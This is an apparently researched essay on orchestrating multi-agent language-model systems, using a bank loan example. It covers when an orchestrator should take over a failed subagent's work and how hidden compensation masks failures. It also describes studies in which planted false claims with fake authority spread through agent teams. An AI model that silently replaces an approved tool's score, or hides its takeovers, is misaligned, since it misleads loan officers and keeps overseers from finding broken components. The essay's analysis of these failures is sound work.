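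Mixing models from different companies is only a partial remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models' answers match each other more than they match the truth, especially if the models are large or come from the same company. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

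Ordinary software can supply some of the missing independence. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a design in which 21 agents construct investment portfolios, recommends combining language models with conventional optimisation programs for this reason. The bank's scoring tool is also conventional software. If the orchestrator replaces the tool's score with its own estimate, it removes the only figure in the draft that did not come from a language model, and a compliance reviewer running on the same model may well find the estimate plausible.

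### When a message is lost or damaged on the way

Even when an agent does its part correctly, the next agent can receive the wrong thing. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied this in more than 29,000 runs, using three models and 100 tasks in areas such as online shopping and software repair. In most runs, they interfered with one message between two agents by dropping it, delaying it past its deadline, removing part of it, altering its content or replacing it with an old one. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2 per cent ended in a failed task.

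Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7 per cent were silent. The share was 76.2 per cent when part of the content was missing and 26.3 per cent when the content was altered. No failures were silent when the worker's evidence never arrived or missed its deadline, because the next agent was left waiting for it.

The researchers arranged the agents in three ways:

- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to an agent that makes the final decision.
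- **Flat:** the same chain, with a second route that carries the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor instructs one worker, receives its evidence, checks it and decides.

With faults, the flat layout succeeded in 53.0 per cent of runs, the sequential one in 3.3 per cent and the hierarchical one in 3.2 per cent. The second route explains most of the difference. When the message from worker to verifier disappeared, the deciding agent in the flat layout still had the evidence. In matched runs with this fault, the flat layout's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others'.

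The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of faults, however. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the evidence as it left the worker, the only point where the flat layout has an alternative route. When the fault occurred earlier, in the request to the worker or the result from its tool, the layouts differed by less than one percentage point. Some tasks also counted as successful only if the expected evidence supported the answer, so a run could fail with the right answer. The results therefore do not show that hierarchies succeed only 3 per cent of the time when something goes wrong.

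The hierarchical layout is the closest to an orchestrator with a subagent, although it has only one worker. It was weak because the supervisor learned about the work only through a single message. A second copy of the risk subagent's report would protect the bank's orchestrator against a lost or damaged message, but not against a subagent that had read the wrong tax return, since both copies would contain the same figure of 3 per cent.

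Consulting the source again can help when receiving another copy of the same information does not. In some administrative tasks, a lost tool result did little harm because the worker later consulted the same system again. In one set of 110 such runs, the agents received a later table in 82, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The other 28 all failed. Zhou and colleagues also tested a repair in which the system checked the evidence and fetched it again if anything was missing or inconsistent. In the sequential layout, this rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first delivery, but none when it also affected later ones.

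Re-delegation, like a retry, will not help if the second subagent uses the same misconfigured tool. Takeover will also go wrong if the orchestrator starts its own calculation from the income figure in the failed subagent's report, so it has to go back to the applicant's records.

### Does an orchestrator contain errors?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising a team. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They kept the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same for each layout. The current version of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark.

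The study is best known for its "error amplification" factors, which are 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under a central orchestrator. Google's announcement, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), describes amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The current paper instead uses the term for an estimate of how coordination failures compound as agents interact, based on the text of their working records. It treats the ratio of final error rates as a separate measure.

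The paper's average success rates show how much the distinction matters:

| Layout | Amplification in the working records | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Independent agents, results combined at the end | 17.2 | 63.0% |
| Agents that debate with each other | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Orchestrator plus direct contact between agents | 5.1 | 54.8% |
| Central orchestrator | 4.4 | 53.7% |

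Independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. They could not have failed 17 times as often, because the single agent already failed 53.4 per cent of the time. Teams with a central orchestrator failed about as often as the single agent. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures of coordination, the amplification factor by itself did not predict success. The figures are some evidence that an orchestrator contains errors better than no coordination, but they are little help in estimating how likely a given mistake is to reach the user.

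In the paper, the independent agents never saw each other's work, so their mistakes went straight into the combined answer. A central orchestrator compared the subagents' reasoning before combining it, which reduced omissions of earlier information by 66.8 per cent and logical contradictions by 36.4 per cent, but accumulated numerical errors by only 24 per cent. A wrong risk score is most like these numerical errors, and a single figure gives the orchestrator little to compare. Coordination also introduced errors, such as misread messages, though in only 1.8 per cent of cases under a central orchestrator.

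These benefits depend on the orchestrator making the comparison. If it only pastes the subagents' reports together, the system is much the same as a set of independent agents.

### How one false claim reaches every agent

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how a single false statement spreads in six common frameworks for building teams of agents. They planted an outdated but plausible notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions, then counted the agents that repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding any that rejected it. In five of the six frameworks, the notice reached every agent, even in some teams with a reviewer or quality-assurance role.

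The researchers describe the spread with a model like those used for epidemics. In each round, an agent has a chance β of adopting a false claim from one colleague who repeats it, and a chance 1 − (1 − β)^k if k colleagues repeat it. For teams with a central hub, the best-fitting value of β was 0.67, so an agent would adopt a claim repeated by two colleagues 89 per cent of the time. The chance that an agent later drops the claim, through self-correction or an outside check, is δ, and its best-fitting value for the same teams was zero.

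In the two frameworks with a central hub, a false claim that began at the hub reached all the agents. One that began with a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of agents in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other, because it could spread only if the hub adopted it.

Later corrections left more work to redo. The agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work when the correction came at the second step, and 3.9 when it came at the sixth. These figures don't measure how persistently the agents hold on to the error. In the bank example, an officer who discovers the wrong income before approval needs a new score and a new compliance review, but after payment the bank has also paid out the money.

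The planted notice had an advantage over an ordinary mistake because it was in an agent's instructions. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims, which seldom affected the final product when they appeared as ordinary messages. When the claims were presented as company policy or as verified by an administrator, their success rate was mostly between 85 and 100 per cent in five frameworks and between 32 and 52 per cent in the sixth. Whether the agents accepted a claim seems to have depended partly on its apparent authority.

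An orchestrator can add that authority by accident. A subagent might report a risk of "3 per cent, based on the only tax return I could open". If the orchestrator then tells the compliance subagent to "review this application, risk score 3 per cent", it drops the caveat and makes the figure part of an instruction. The compliance subagent cannot tell that the score was in doubt.

### When the error starts with the orchestrator

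If the orchestrator accepts a bad score from a subagent, it passes that score to the compliance review, the draft and the loan officer. If it replaces the failed part with a bad estimate of its own, the estimate goes to the same places, but without the check a subagent's score gets from the orchestrator.

Suppose the risk subagent is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the orchestrator catches half of those errors. Wrong scores then reach the compliance review in 5 per cent of cases. If nobody checks the orchestrator's own estimates, a takeover is safer than another attempt by the subagent only if those estimates are wrong in less than 5 per cent of cases, not just less than 10.

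An independent check on the estimate would lower that bar, provided it can stop the estimate from being passed on. Xie and colleagues built a filter that checks each claim before the next agent sees it. Its strictest setting kept false claims out of the final product in 94 per cent of runs. When they removed only the step that blocks a suspect message or sends it back, the figure was 3 per cent, compared with 2 per cent with no filter.

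If no such check is available, the orchestrator can leave the risk line empty. This may delay the loan, but it keeps the compliance reviewer and the officer from relying on a false figure.

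## When does taking over rescue the task?

Leaving the risk line empty keeps a false figure out of the loan file but leaves the applicant without a decision. If the orchestrator can work out the missing part correctly, an answer usually helps the officer more than a failure notice. Whether it can do so depends largely on why the subagent failed and whether the orchestrator has reliable information to start from.

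### The case for doing the work directly

Taking over also saves the orchestrator from writing a new assignment for a second subagent. That assignment would have to include everything the first subagent needed for the risk calculation and anything the failure revealed. The orchestrator already has the conversation with the officer and the results of the other subagents. If the officer mentioned that the applicant changed jobs in March, for example, the orchestrator has a reason not to rely on last year's income.

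According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), critical details are often lost or summarised away after several handoffs. The guide also treats direct work as a normal part of an orchestrator's job. In Claude Code, the main agent writes code, edits files and runs commands itself, and uses subagents to search a large codebase or investigate independent questions.

The best evidence that an orchestrator can do without some of its subagents comes from GitHub, which changed its coding agent, Copilot CLI, to delegate less. The company used language models to review full session records for wasted effort. The review showed that the main agent sometimes started subagents for tasks that were already narrow, obvious or fully described in the assignment. The subagent then searched the code again for information the main agent already had. Some subagents also used outdated or incorrect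 file paths.

Under the new policy, the main agent handles focused work itself, such as finding and reading a file, making a change and checking it. It delegates when a task needs broad exploration or separate context, or can run in parallel with other work. When GitHub compared the new policy with the old one on real users, tool failures per session fell by 23 per cent and 95th-percentile waiting time fell by 5 per cent. GitHub found no regression in its quality measures.

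These main agents did the work from the start, so they were not recovering from a subagent's failure. GitHub also counted failures per session, not per call, so part of the drop may reflect fewer calls. Even so, removing the subagent from small, well-defined tasks did no measurable harm, which suggests that an orchestrator can safely take back such tasks.

Anthropic gives similar advice about its own models in *Prompting best practices*, which warns that Claude Opus 4.6 may start subagents to explore code when a plain text search would be faster, and that Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models. If a model delegates too much, the guide suggests telling it to work directly on simple tasks, sequential steps, single-file edits and anything that needs context carried from one step to the next.

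Claude briefs' *Agent Decomposition* (2026) describes an Anthropic workshop that applied this thinking to an inventory assistant with a 400-line prompt, too many tools and several subagents whose work was hard to inspect. The rebuilt version relied mostly on code execution and skills, which are sets of instructions the agent loads when needed. It kept one separate agent for a part of the work that still needed isolation.

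Cost is another reason to use fewer subagents. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports that systems with several agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) as a single agent. Anthropic's guidance, quoted in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77* (panicdev, 2026), describes teams that spent months building such systems and then got equivalent results from one agent with a better prompt.

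The case for takeover may grow stronger as models improve. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these go out of date. For example, a bank might have added a subagent because an older model misread tax returns, but a newer orchestrator might read them correctly. Better models can also make better use of subagents, however. The same article reports that letting Opus 4.6 start subagents improved its result on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, by 2.8 per cent over the best single-agent runs.

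Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* also gives instructions that come close to a policy on takeover. For long tasks that nobody is watching, it offers a sample prompt that tells the model to retry after errors and gather missing information itself, but only through reversible actions that follow from the original request. A companion prompt tells the model that if parts of the task remain blocked, it should still deliver the rest and "say exactly what you left out and why". In the bank example, the orchestrator would try to obtain the risk score, finish the rest of the draft either way, and explain any gap.

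### What happens when the model replaces a broken tool?

Chen and colleagues tested recovery from planted failures more directly, in the chain of calculations that they later presented as a loan approval. Each stage uses the number from the stage before, so the researchers could check the final answer exactly. They planted five types of fault. In the bank, these might look as follows:

- **Tool failure:** the scoring tool does not work.
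- **Ambiguous delegation:** the assignment says "process the figures" without naming the calculation.
- **Context pollution:** a wrong income from an earlier step is in the file.
- **Conflicting outputs:** two subagents report different incomes.
- **Premature action:** the compliance review starts before the score is ready.

The main runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 30 runs of each fault in each version of the task:

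| Planted fault | Correct, plain arithmetic | Correct, loan version | Later stages corrupted, on average (arithmetic / loan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | 100% | 70% | 0.0 / 0.6 |
| Ambiguous delegation | 30% | 40% | 1.4 / 1.2 |
| Context pollution | 0% | 0% | 2.0 / 2.0 |
| Conflicting outputs | 0% | 0% | 2.0 / 2.0 |
| Premature action | 0% | 0% | 2.0 / 2.0 |

Tool failure is the clearest case of a successful takeover, because the failure was visible to the model, and the model had the right inputs and could do the sum without the tool. When the assignment was ambiguous, the model had to guess the intended operation and was right about a third of the time. Retrying did not help with the last three faults, because they persisted on the next attempt.

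Recovery from a tool failure became less reliable when the same calculation was described in business terms. A developer who tests takeover on clean examples may therefore overestimate how well it will work in an office.

Chen and colleagues repeated the arithmetic version with two other Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5. All three models recovered from every tool failure, and none recovered from context pollution or premature action. Opus 4.8, the strongest, got the right answer in 10 per cent of the runs with conflicting outputs, but did worse than the other two on ambiguous assignments.

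The researchers also varied the length of the chain and planted a single fault in the first stage. When the model had recalculated a broken tool's value, no later stage was affected at any length. For the other faults, the average number of corrupted later stages rose steadily:

| Stages in the chain | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later stages corrupted | 0.93 | 1.85 | 2.80 | 3.63 | 4.67 |

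The researchers acknowledge that much of this increase follows from the design, because every stage depends on the one before. A real compliance reviewer might notice an odd income and stop. The table is more useful as a reminder that if the orchestrator takes over early and replaces the first figure with a wrong one, every later stage may use it.

In a further experiment, the model recovered far more often when it had a trusted value to check against. The researchers gave it the correct value from the preceding stage and permission to fix anything inconsistent with it, and it recovered from 67 per cent of the faults that did not involve a broken tool. When they removed the trusted value but left the permission in place, recovery fell to 8 per cent, the same as with no special policy. The comparison rests on only 24 pairs of runs, but the difference is large. A bank's orchestrator has a trusted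 value to check against if it has the applicant's current tax return, but not if it has only the failed subagent's summary.

A single model worked through the whole simulated chain, so the results give little evidence about whether an orchestrator would notice that a separate subagent had failed or could do a specialist's work.

In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues compared solving a three-step sum all at once with solving it step by step from a plan. The final answer was right in all 40 runs, but the all-at-once answers contained on average only 37 per cent of the intermediate results in a form another agent could have used, while the planned answers contained all of them. An orchestrator that takes over can reduce this loss by writing down the income it used and each step of its estimate, so that the officer can check more than the final figure.

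### Choosing a repair that fits the fault

The orchestrator also has to weigh takeover against repairs that take less work. The system in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* diagnoses a failure before choosing a response. It can retry, repair the request, substitute another tool, fetch fresh information, make a new plan, give a reduced answer, escalate or stop. For example, it pauses and retries after a timeout, but searches again if its information is outdated. Each action uses part of a fixed budget, and a verifier checks the outcome.

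The researchers tested this system on 100 artificial tasks with simulated tools, such as order lookups and shipping estimates. They ran each task with five methods and six rates of fault, from none to frequent, for a total of 9,000 runs:

| Method | Response to a fault | Success, all runs | Success, frequent faults | Average calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static workflow | None | 70.1% | 49.3% | 1.61 |
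| Retry only | Repeats the failed step | 94.5% | 86.7% | 2.24 |
| ReAct-style | Alternates reasoning and action, without a diagnosis | 94.1% | 85.7% | 3.63 |
| Full replanning | Discards the attempt and plans again | 93.8% | 85.2% | 3.63 |
| Self-healing | Diagnoses the fault and chooses a repair | 98.8% | 97.3% | 3.25 |

Diagnosis helped most when few recovery attempts were allowed. With one attempt, self-healing succeeded in 94.0 per cent of runs, full replanning in 88.2 per cent and retrying in 85.3 per cent. With five attempts, all three succeeded in more than 99 per cent. If the bank can wait, a simple retry may do nearly as well as a sophisticated system.

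The overall figures look high partly because many runs contained no fault. When a tool was unavailable, self-healing succeeded in 75.3 per cent of runs and retrying in 64.4 per cent. Self-healing succeeded in every run with outdated information. Its weakest result therefore came when no agent could reach a tool, which is the fault most likely to prompt a takeover.

In a separate experiment, the tools returned plausible but wrong answers without reporting an error. Self-healing with its verifier caught all of them. Without the verifier, it passed on a wrong answer in 17.6 per cent of runs, slightly worse than the other methods. But the verifier used the benchmark's own criteria for a successful task, which a bank would not have when assessing a new applicant.

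The main benchmark simulated the model's behaviour as well as the tools. When the researchers tried a live model on 15 tasks, self-healing, retrying and replanning all succeeded every time, so this small test showed no gain in correctness from diagnosis. The researchers also wrote both the tasks and the faults, which may favour their own system. The results better support a more modest conclusion, that making a whole new plan is wasteful when one request contains a typing error.

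Substitution is the closest of the eight actions to a takeover, though none is quite one. In a substitution, the orchestrator replaces the tool's calculation with its own. The researchers consider a substitute valid only if its meaning, permissions and side effects are compatible with the original's. An orchestrator that adds up the applicant's debts itself meets that condition, but one that estimates the risk of default does not, because its 4 per cent estimate comes from a different method than the bank's score.

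### What the orchestrator may lack

The bank's scoring tool may use data on thousands of past loans that the orchestrator has never seen. However well the model reasons, it cannot reconstruct the tool's result from one applicant's file. The same applies to a subagent with access to a private database or with specialised instructions that the orchestrator has not read. (If the orchestrator does have the tool, whether it may use it is a separate question of permission.)

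A takeover also fills the orchestrator's context. Any files the orchestrator reads for the risk calculation stay there while it moves on to the compliance review and the draft.

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026), by a software engineer, describes a Claude Code session in which checking on subagents crowded the orchestrator's context. Four subagents were working on a program when the orchestrator suggested checking on them. The tool returned one subagent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, and a second check did the same. Garg notes that those tokens are paid for once, but the orchestrator has to pick out what matters from a more crowded context for the rest of the session. This is one incident, and Garg had no measurements of how much the orchestrator's later work suffered.

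Reprocessing the records from a takeover can cost little. If a takeover adds 40,000 tokens of records and the session continues for 30 more turns, the model processes 1.2 million tokens again. Anthropic charges $0.25 per million tokens for text that Fable 5.1 has already stored, so this costs about 30 cents. The effect on the quality of later work could matter far more, but the price doesn't measure it.

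After the two lost reviews, rulestack advised reading a subagent's transcript before declaring it unresponsive. That check can prevent an unnecessary takeover, but Garg's experience suggests that a full transcript may add more text to the orchestrator's context than the takeover would have. Reading only the last message, or a short file in which the subagent records its verdict, avoids most of the problem. If the failed part requires a lot of reading, a fresh subagent is usually better than a takeover.

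An orchestrator that runs on the same model as the subagent also tends to make the same mistakes. In the earlier example of two such agents, each wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the second exposed only about a third of the first's errors. An orchestrator that is right in 95 per cent of all cases may therefore be right in only about a third of those its subagent misjudged.

The orchestrator's general record is a poor guide to its chance of success when it takes over after an error of judgement, as when a reviewer has rejected the subagent's reasoning. After a timeout, its chance is close to usual, because a timeout isn't evidence of how hard the case is.

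An orchestrator can also replace a correct answer, as it did with the novel's publication year. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment with difficult science questions in which at least one agent had the correct answer 95.5 per cent of the time, but the orchestrated group gave it only 87.4 per cent of the time. The system therefore lost some correct answers when it combined the agents' work, so disagreement alone is a weak reason to take over.

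### How sure does the orchestrator need to be?

A simple model can show how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The orchestrator has two options, to report the failure at once or to attempt the work itself. The model uses six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the orchestrator's own attempt is right.
- *q* is the chance that a check catches a wrong attempt, which the orchestrator then reports as a failure.
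- *V* is the value of a right result.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong result that nobody catches.
- *R* is the value of an honest report of the failure.
- *c* is the cost of trying.

An attempt can end in three ways. It is right with probability *p*, wrong but caught with probability (1 − *p*)*q*, and wrong and uncaught with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The orchestrator should take over if the average value of those outcomes, less the cost of trying, is greater than the value of an immediate report:

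*pV* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*qR* − *c* > *R*

Suppose a right result is worth 100 points and an honest report 40, and making an attempt subtracts 5. The orchestrator is right 80 per cent of the time, and a check catches half of its errors, in which case the orchestrator reports the failure. If an uncaught error subtracts 300 points, the attempt is worth 80 − 30 + 4 − 5 = 49, which is more than 40, so the orchestrator should take over. With a 3,000-point penalty, the attempt is worth −221, so it should report the failure instead.

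Solving for *p* gives the lowest chance of success at which a takeover is worthwhile:

*p* > [(1 − *q*)(*R* + *L*) + *c*] / [*V* − *qR* + (1 − *q*)*L*]

With the same values for *V*, *R* and *c*, the thresholds are:

| Loss from an uncaught error | No errors caught (*q* = 0) | Half caught (*q* = 0.5) | Nine in ten caught (*q* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 300 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
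| 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The model in Chen and colleagues' loan version recovered from 70 per cent of tool failures. If a bank's orchestrator did equally well and a check caught half of its errors, a takeover would be worthwhile when an uncaught error costs 30 but not when it costs 300. If the check caught nine errors in ten, a takeover would be worthwhile at 300 too. For a moderately costly mistake, a better check can therefore strengthen the case for takeover as much as a better orchestrator can. Telling the officer that the 4 per cent is an estimate also helps, because the officer is then more likely to examine it.

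The threshold also rises with the value of the report. With a loss of 300 and half of the errors caught, if a report is worth nothing, perhaps because the office is closed and the offer expires tonight, the threshold is 0.62. If an analyst can calculate the score within the hour, the report might be worth 80, and the threshold rises to 0.93.

The model compares takeover only with an immediate report, although a retry or a second subagent may be better than either. It gives a correct answer the same value whatever its source, but the loan officer may have little use for an accurate estimate that did not come from the bank's approved tool. It also assumes that checks never reject a correct answer, and that a failure reported after a takeover attempt is worth as much as one reported immediately.

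A more serious difficulty is that the orchestrator has to estimate *p*, and a model that is wrong about the risk may also be wrong about its own reliability. *p* and *q* are also not independent. If the reviewer runs on the same model as the orchestrator, *q* will be lowest for the mistakes the orchestrator is most likely to make. It is also hard to assign a fixed penalty of 5 to trying, because a crowded context can affect every later part of the task.

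Finally, the model covers only one applicant at a time. If the scoring tool reads the wrong year for everyone, reporting the failure may lead someone to fix the tool, and that fix is worth more when more applications are still to come. An orchestrator that judges each takeover separately could find every one worthwhile and leave the tool broken for months.

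## What harm does hidden compensation do?

Hidden compensation misleads the loan officer and keeps the people who run the system from seeing how often the risk subagent fails. The subagent can get steadily worse while most drafts remain correct, and the bank may find out only when the orchestrator can no longer compensate.

### How a high success rate hides a failing subagent

Suppose the risk subagent fails on 20 of every 100 applications, and the orchestrator works out the right score itself for 90 per cent of those failures. The subagent supplies 80 right scores and the orchestrator 18, so the system succeeds 98 per cent of the time.

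Then the subagent's failure rate rises to 50 per cent, perhaps because an update has broken the scoring tool for self-employed applicants. The orchestrator now supplies 45 of the right scores, and the system still succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Some months later, the bank moves to a cheaper orchestrator model that cannot do the calculation. The new model cannot make up for the subagent's failures, so the success rate drops to 50 per cent.

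An overseer who sees only the final results gets a very different picture from one who also sees figures for each component:

| Stage | End-to-end figure | Component figures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 98 of 100 scores right | Subagent right in 80 cases; orchestrator covers 18 of 20 failures |
| Subagent gets worse | 95 of 100 right | Subagent right in 50 cases; orchestrator covers 45 of 50 failures |
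| Cover stops | 50 of 100 right | Subagent right in 50 cases; orchestrator covers none of 50 failures |

If *f* is the subagent's failure rate and *c* is the share of failures that the orchestrator covers, the system's success rate is 1 − *f*(1 − *c*). With *c* at 0.9, a rise of 30 percentage points in the subagent's failure rate lowers the success rate by only 3 points. A higher *c* hides the rise even more, and at 0.99 the same rise would take the success rate from 99.8 to 99.5 per cent.

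Such a small change is hard to tell from chance. If the bank handles 100 applications a week, wrong scores rise from about two a week to about five, but roughly one normal week in twenty would have five or more. A rise in subagent failures from 20 to 50 would be obvious in the first week. The bank may also lack a reliable end-to-end figure, since it learns how good its risk scores were only as borrowers repay or default.

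The overseer is also likely to wrongly blame the new model for the collapse, because the success rate fell when the bank changed the orchestrator. Going back to the old model would restore the 95 per cent success rate but leave the scoring tool broken. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, notes more generally that an end-to-end score shows that something failed but not what to fix. It adds that evaluations of single components are rare, especially for coding agents.

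An orchestrator could plausibly cover for 90 per cent of some kinds of failure, but not of others. The model that Chen and colleagues tested, for example, recovered from most tool failures but not from corrupted context. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from only 3.3 to 25.9 per cent of malformed tool calls caused by hardware faults. If the bank's orchestrator covered for only 20 per cent of failures, the success rate would fall from 84 to 60 per cent when the subagent got worse, and the bank would notice. Hidden compensation therefore becomes a bigger problem as orchestrators become more capable.

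### What the autopilot hid from the crew

*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes the same harm in aviation. It argues that automation causes trouble mainly when it gives people too little feedback. If an autopilot compensates smoothly for a fault, the crew is unprepared when the autopilot can no longer do so.

One of Norman's cases is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles in February 1985. At 41,000 feet, the outer right engine lost power, and the uneven thrust pushed the plane to the right. The autopilot kept the wings roughly level by turning the control wheel to the left. It had no control over the rudder, which pilots normally use to correct for a lost engine. As the plane slowed, it needed more correction, until the autopilot could no longer hold it. The plane rolled over and dived, and the captain regained control only at about 9,500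 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

According to Norman, the crew was unaware of the developing problem and then had too little time to find its cause. But the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) found that the captain knew about the engine problem and that the crew had more than enough time to react. It named the captain's distraction and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

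The two accounts agree that the autopilot concealed the approaching loss of control. For 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain left it engaged and concentrated on the falling airspeed. The control wheel had moved from between 6 and 10 degrees left to about 23 degrees, but he did not regularly check it. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

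The captain's case suggests that an overseer needs to know more than that a component has failed. The captain also needed to know how hard the autopilot was working and how much more it could do. At the bank, a note that the risk subagent failed on one application is useful to the officer, but the people who maintain the system need to know that the orchestrator's share of the scores has risen from a fifth to half.

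Norman also imagines a captain who hands the controls to a first officer instead of an autopilot. The first officer would probably remark that the plane needed more and more correction, and someone would look for the reason. The autopilots of the time could not make such remarks. Norman thought automation would have to be more intelligent to notice unusual compensation in general and mention it in a natural way.

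Unlike an autopilot, a language model can easily write such a remark. But if the orchestrator starts each application with an empty context, it has no record that this is its fiftieth takeover of the week. Time also matters less in the bank, because an analyst can usually calculate a risk score the next morning, while a pilot may have seconds to take over from an autopilot.

### Compensation that runs out

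The psychologist David Woods and colleagues found the same pattern in other fields, including medicine. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) calls the handover from a struggling autopilot to an unprepared crew a "bumpy transfer of control". *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) uses "decompensation" to describe a system exhausting its ability to respond as problems build up. Performance can hold up well until that point and then collapse.

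In the loan example, the cover stopped because the bank changed the model. It could also run out by itself. Suppose the orchestrator has a fixed budget of computing time, enough for 30 takeovers in every 100 applications, and still gets 90 per cent of them right:

| Subagent failures per 100 | Takeovers attempted | Right scores per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 98 |
| 30 | 30 | 97 |
| 40 | 30 | 87 |
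| 50 | 30 | 77 |

Every ten additional failures reduce the bank's correct scores by one until there are 30 failures, and by ten after that. The success rate hardly indicates that this change is coming, but the share of the budget in use does, because it rises from two thirds to all of it. Woods calls using up this capacity "saturation" and considers the risk of it the main thing to measure.

Woods also explains how successful compensation can undermine itself. When people quietly fill the gaps in a system, managers may not see the gaps and may cut the resources used to fill them. Managers at a bank who see 98 per cent success might reduce the orchestrator's budget or reassign the analyst who could calculate scores by hand.

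Woods considers the ability to stretch beyond normal limits essential, because every system eventually meets something its designers did not expect, so this is not an argument against takeover. The analogy also applies only when many tasks share a limit, such as a budget or a crowded context. On a single flight, the strain builds up from one minute to the next. But if the orchestrator handles each loan separately and has plenty of computing time, covering yesterday's failures does not reduce its ability to cover today's.

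### Nurses who solved problems and told nobody

Hidden compensation can also stop an organisation from learning. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) reports on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine US hospitals, and on interviews with 12 nurses. The researchers chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing.

The researchers saw 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, meaning unnecessary or incorrectly performed tasks, and 166 were problems that blocked a nurse's work, such as missing medicines, broken equipment or incomplete information. In 93 per cent of the problems, the nurse did what was needed to continue caring for the patient and took no further action. In the other 7 per cent, the nurse also alerted someone to the problem, which the researchers counted as a start on fixing its cause.

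One night nurse, for example, ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit. Her patients got clean beds, but the linen service did not learn that its deliveries were too small, and the other unit had less linen. Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift coping with such failures.

Tucker and Edmondson attributed this to how the hospitals were run, not to laziness. Most of the nurses they watched for a full shift stayed on afterwards without pay. The hospitals valued people who solved problems independently, left them little spare time and kept managers at a distance. Seventy per cent of the nurses interviewed believed that their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions alone. They conclude that a hospital learns more from a "noisy complainer", who fixes the immediate problem and also tells the manager and the supply department.

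These figures do not describe hospitals in general, because the sample was small and one hospital accounted for about a third of the observation time. The researchers recorded whether nurses reported problems but did not measure how much longer the unreported ones lasted, so their claim that workarounds prevented improvement is a reasonable inference.

An orchestrator is in a similar position to the nurses when it concentrates on the current task and has no easy way to reach whoever maintains the broken part. Instructing it to finish the work without asking questions is like the managers expecting nurses to cope alone.

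Reporting is easier for an orchestrator than for a nurse, however. A tired nurse has to find time for a phone call and may worry about seeming incompetent. An orchestrator can add a line to its report for a fraction of a cent, and the surrounding software can count takeovers even if the orchestrator never mentions them. But an orchestrator with no memory of earlier tasks can't recognize a recurring problem the way a nurse who runs out of linen every week can, so someone has to collect its reports to see the pattern.

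### What evidence is there from AI systems?

No published study seems to have directly measured how often orchestrators hide their compensation for failed subagents, or how much longer faults last as a result. Existing benchmarks can easily miss hidden compensation. Chen and colleagues check whether the final answer is correct, so a hidden takeover scores as well as a disclosed one. Ding and colleagues measure how often the main agent fails to delegate when it should, but they count a task as delegated once the main agent has called a working subagent, even if the main agent then discards the result and does the task itself.

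An experiment on this question would need to make a subagent fail at a known rate, allow the orchestrator to take over its work, and check both the answer and the report. The tests of broken tools described earlier are similar, but they do not involve a subagent whose work the orchestrator can redo without saying so.

The nearest evidence on the mechanism comes from Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. They had four openly available models solve 120 arithmetic problems in four stages: extracting the facts, setting up the calculation, computing it and formatting the answer. In the basic version, each stage saw only the output of the one before. The researchers then made the first stage pass on a wrong value every time, and varied whether the later stages could also see the original problem. The results for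 one of the models, Qwen3-14B, were:

| First stage | Later stages see the original problem? | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Works normally | No | 57% |
| Always passes on a wrong value | No | 21% |
| Always passes on a wrong value | Yes | 60% |
| Works normally | Yes | 87% |

A pipeline with a completely broken first stage therefore scored about as well as one with a working first stage, because its later stages could go back to the problem. An overseer who saw only the scores, 57 and 60 per cent, could not tell which pipeline needed repair. Giving later stages access to the problem lets them take over failed work, but it also makes the failure easier to hide.

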